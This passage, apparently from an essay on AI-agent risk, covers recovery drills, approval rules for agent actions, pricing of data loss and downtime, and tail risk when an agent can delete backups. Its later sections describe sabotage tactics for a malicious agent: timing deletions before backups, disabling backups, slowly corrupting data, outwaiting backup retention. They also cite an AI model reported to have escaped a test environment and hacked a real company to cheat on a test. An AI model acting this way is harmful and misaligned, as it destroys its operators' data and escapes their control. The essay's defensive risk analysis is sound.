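One drill gives one pair of numbers, which may be unusually good or bad. Suppose the online shop runs ten drills at random times and drops the orders table in each. No orders come in after the drop, so the lost work equals the actual recovery point. The results below are invented.

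| | Actual recovery point | Actual recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Median drill | 11 hours | 5 hours |
| Mean | 15.6 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Worst drill | 61 hours | 20 hours |
| Owner's target | 24 hours | 4 hours |
| Drills that met the target | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

In the worst drill for data, the last two nightly backups had failed unnoticed, so the recovery point was 61 hours instead of 13. Reporting only the mean would have hidden this, because the mean was 15.6 hours, well within the RPO. The shop should keep each drill's lost work, downtime and outside effects together, because it matters whether the worst results occur in the same incident.

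Ten drills can't rule out rare failures. Even if none of them ends in a total loss, the true rate of total loss could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens in 2% of incidents, the shop would need about 149 drills. The shop would do better to stage the rare failure, for example by deleting the backups, and estimate its likelihood separately.

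### Deciding what the agent may do alone

The shop can compare the drill results with the owner's tolerances. If the worst result is within them and the action has no lasting effects outside the system, the agent can act without approval. If the only problem is lost data, taking a snapshot before the agent acts may solve it. If recovery takes too long or effects would remain outside the system, a person should approve the action first.

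| Action | What the drills showed | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Edit one product description | Staff bring back the old text in minutes | Run freely |
| Move many products to new categories | A full restore loses up to a day of orders, but with a snapshot staff can reset just the categories | Take a snapshot first |
| Drop the orders table | The shop closes for longer than its RTO in most drills | Ask for approval |
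| Refund customers | A restore does not bring the money back | Ask for approval above $500 in total |
| Delete a backup | No recent copy is left | Remove the permission |

These rules depend on the system as well as the command. *POLAR* uses the same 0.80 score threshold for every tool, whereas under these rules the agent might drop a table of old search queries without approval but need it to drop the orders table. The agent must also have no access to the snapshot.

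Approval works only if the approver understands the request. Grigorev let the destructive command run because he thought it would delete only duplicates. An approval request that included the age of the newest backup and the usual recovery time might have made him stop and check.

The shop should repeat the drills when it changes the agent's model, permissions or backup schedule. The European Union requires financial companies to run a test at least once a year and after substantive changes, which seems a reasonable minimum. The work is manageable if the shop runs drills for each system rather than for each tool, since dozens of tools may act on the same database. The shop can also automate much of it, as Grigorev does with his nightly restore.

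### Pricing the losses

Tolerances show whether a recovery is acceptable, but not how much a company should spend to improve it. Keeton and colleagues' penalty rates, one for lost data and one for downtime, can help with this. Their tool calculates the worst-case data loss and recovery time for each possible backup design, multiplies them by the two rates and adds the cost of the equipment. It then picks the design with the lowest yearly total, assuming one disaster a year destroys the main site. The RPO and RTO are results of this calculation, so the company doesn't have to guess them beforehand.

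For student accounts, with both penalty rates at $500 an hour, the tool chose tape backups every 12 hours and no spare equipment. A disaster would destroy up to 36 hours of data and take up to 42 hours to repair, for a penalty of up to $39,000. That is small compared with the design's total cost of $301,000 a year, so better protection would not pay for itself.

For a central bank where each hour of lost data costs $50 million and each hour of outage costs $5 million, the chosen design was a second site that receives every change immediately. No data would be lost, but the 30 seconds needed to switch sites would still cost about $42,000.

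Keeton and colleagues assume that the backup survives and leave its failure to future work. This assumption is often reasonable for fires and broken disks, but it leaves out the most damaging case for an agent whose credentials also let it delete the backups.

Suppose a larger online shop has the same incident as the one described at the start, with 13 hours of lost orders and 6.5 hours of downtime, but receives 200 orders an hour. It loses 2,600 orders. Staff rebuild 2,080 of them from payment records and emails, and the other 520 are gone for good, at $50 each. An hour of downtime costs $4,000. The incident then costs:

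520 × $50 + 6.5 × $4,000 = $26,000 + $26,000 = $52,000

In Keeton and colleagues' terms, the penalty rate for lost data is $2,000 an hour. The total leaves out staff time for re-entering orders, which would add $5,200, or a tenth of the total, at five minutes an order and $30 an hour.

Now suppose that in 2% of incidents the agent also destroys the backups, and that this costs the shop $2 million. The mean cost per incident is:

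0.98 × $52,000 + 0.02 × $2,000,000 = $90,960

The rare case supplies $40,000 of this, or 44%. The result depends heavily on the 2%, which the shop can hardly know.

| Share of incidents that also destroy the backups | Mean cost per incident | Part of the mean due to those incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $52,000 | 0% |
| 1% | $71,480 | 28% |
| 2% | $90,960 | 44% |
| 5% | $149,400 | 67% |

Each incident in this example costs either $52,000 or $2 million, so a shop with enough savings to cover the mean of $90,960 could still go bankrupt. With four incidents a year, the shop has about an 8% chance of losing the backups in any given year and a 55% chance over ten years.

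An assessment should therefore report the cost of rare, very expensive incidents as well as the mean. One common measure is the average cost of the worst 5% of incidents, which financial risk managers call expected shortfall. Here it is $831,200, about nine times the mean. The assessment should also include the worst case and its estimated probability, so that readers can substitute their own probability.

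The split also shows where to spend money. Halving the downtime would save about $12,700 per incident on average. Keeping an equally recent backup where the agent can't delete it would save about $39,000 and remove the risk of bankruptcy. If the shop had looked only at ordinary incidents, it would have bought faster recovery.

### Harms without a price and targets that are too lax

Money can't measure every harm. Pricing each hour that a hospital's records are unavailable would imply that enough savings elsewhere could make up for a death. The hospital should first set an MTD that no saving can justify exceeding, then use prices to compare the designs that meet it. Keeton and colleagues allow for this by letting users of their tool fix a maximum RPO or RTO that a law requires. The third entry, for outside effects that remain after compensation, should stay a list where those effects have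 no sensible price.

The owner sets the limits, so an owner who accepts a month of lost data can pass every drill with poor backups. Publishing the actual recovery point and recovery time alongside the pass rate makes this easy to spot, but only if someone outside the company looks at them.

The people who set recovery targets often don't bear the loss. The drivers whose bookings disappeared had no say in how PocketOS made its backups. A company whose customers would bear the loss should ask them how much data loss and downtime they could tolerate, or at least tell them its recovery figures before they sign a contract.

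Financial regulation partly addresses this. The Act's Recital 50, reproduced on Springlex (2022), lets companies set their recovery objectives flexibly but says they should have to assess the potential effect on the whole market. Article 12 adds that the objectives must ensure agreed service levels even in extreme scenarios. Neither provision sets a numerical limit, so a company can still choose a lax target, but it has to consider the effect on others. Most businesses that use agents have no comparable duty.

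### Better recovery and riskier use

Good recovery may encourage companies to take more risks with their agents. Snowflake, which sells data storage with recovery features, predicts in *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* that the most successful businesses will be those that give agents the most autonomy and are confident they can recover from mistakes.

This could be reasonable, since autonomy is useful and a company that recovers quickly can tolerate more mistakes. But better recovery may reduce ordinary losses without reducing the rare, very large ones. Suppose the larger shop has one incident a year and improves its recovery enough to cut the cost of an ordinary incident from $52,000 to $13,000. It then gives its agents more freedom, and incidents rise to four a year. Ordinary incidents would still cost $52,000 a year, so the shop might think the extra autonomy has cost it nothing.

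But the company now runs the 2% risk of losing its backups four times a year, and its expected yearly cost rises from $90,960 to $210,960. A company that wants to give its agents more freedom should therefore first check that the new permissions don't also reach the backups, and it should track cost per year as well as cost per incident. It is unclear whether companies behave this way, and Snowflake's post is a sales argument rather than evidence that they do.

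### An agent that means harm

Using averages means assuming that damage comes at a random moment. This is fair for mistakes, which the incidents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club appear to have been. But an agent that wanted to cause damage, or that an attacker controlled, could act just before a backup finishes, when a restore loses the most work.

An agent that deliberately causes damage can do more than choose when to act. If it can switch off the backups and nobody checks them for a week, the recovery point moves back by another week. If it corrupts data a little at a time over a long period, staff may not be able to tell which copy is clean. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* includes this pattern in its classification of attacks but does not test it. The agent could also wait until the last clean backup expires, which takes 89 days on Railway's longest schedule.

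For an agent that means harm, the assessment should use the worst case its credentials allow instead of the average. The 2% in the priced example was how often a mistake reaches the backups by accident. An agent that means harm and can delete the backups will do so, so the relevant figure for the shop is $2 million, about 22 times the mean. Drills still help because they can show whether the credentials allow an agent to delete the backups.

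Planning for the worst case would rule out fewer useful agents than critics might fear, even though almost any permission allows some serious damage. Keeping backups in a separate account and alerting staff when a backup fails make the worst case much less severe, and neither takes anything useful away from the agent. Recovery measures don't show how likely worst-case behaviour is. Druva's post mentions an AI model that broke out of a test environment and spent four days hacking into a real company to cheat on the test. It was not trying to destroy data, but it clearly acted against the wishes of the people running it.

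### From one system to a catastrophe

A drill on one system gives a poor estimate of recovery time when many fail together. When 400 systems were damaged and staff could restore only 10 at a time, six-hour restores took ten days in total. Larger drills can partly address this, and Atlassian decided to run them after its mass deletion. A company should also calculate the queue from the number of systems an agent can reach and the number that staff can restore at once.

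Outside help may be scarce too. If a widely used agent deleted the data of a thousand Railway customers on the same day, most of them would probably wait much longer than PocketOS did. No customer could discover this with its own drill, so the hosting company or a regulator would have to test for it.

Some harms cannot be undone, however well recovery is rehearsed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* also covers the development of new biological and chemical weapons, and restoring a system cannot bring back the people such a weapon kills. Recovery measures assume that someone will be able to do the recovery, with working equipment, a clean copy and enough time. An agent with excellent recovery figures for a company's databases could still be dangerous if it also had access to a laboratory, so those figures should never count as evidence that catastrophic risk is low.
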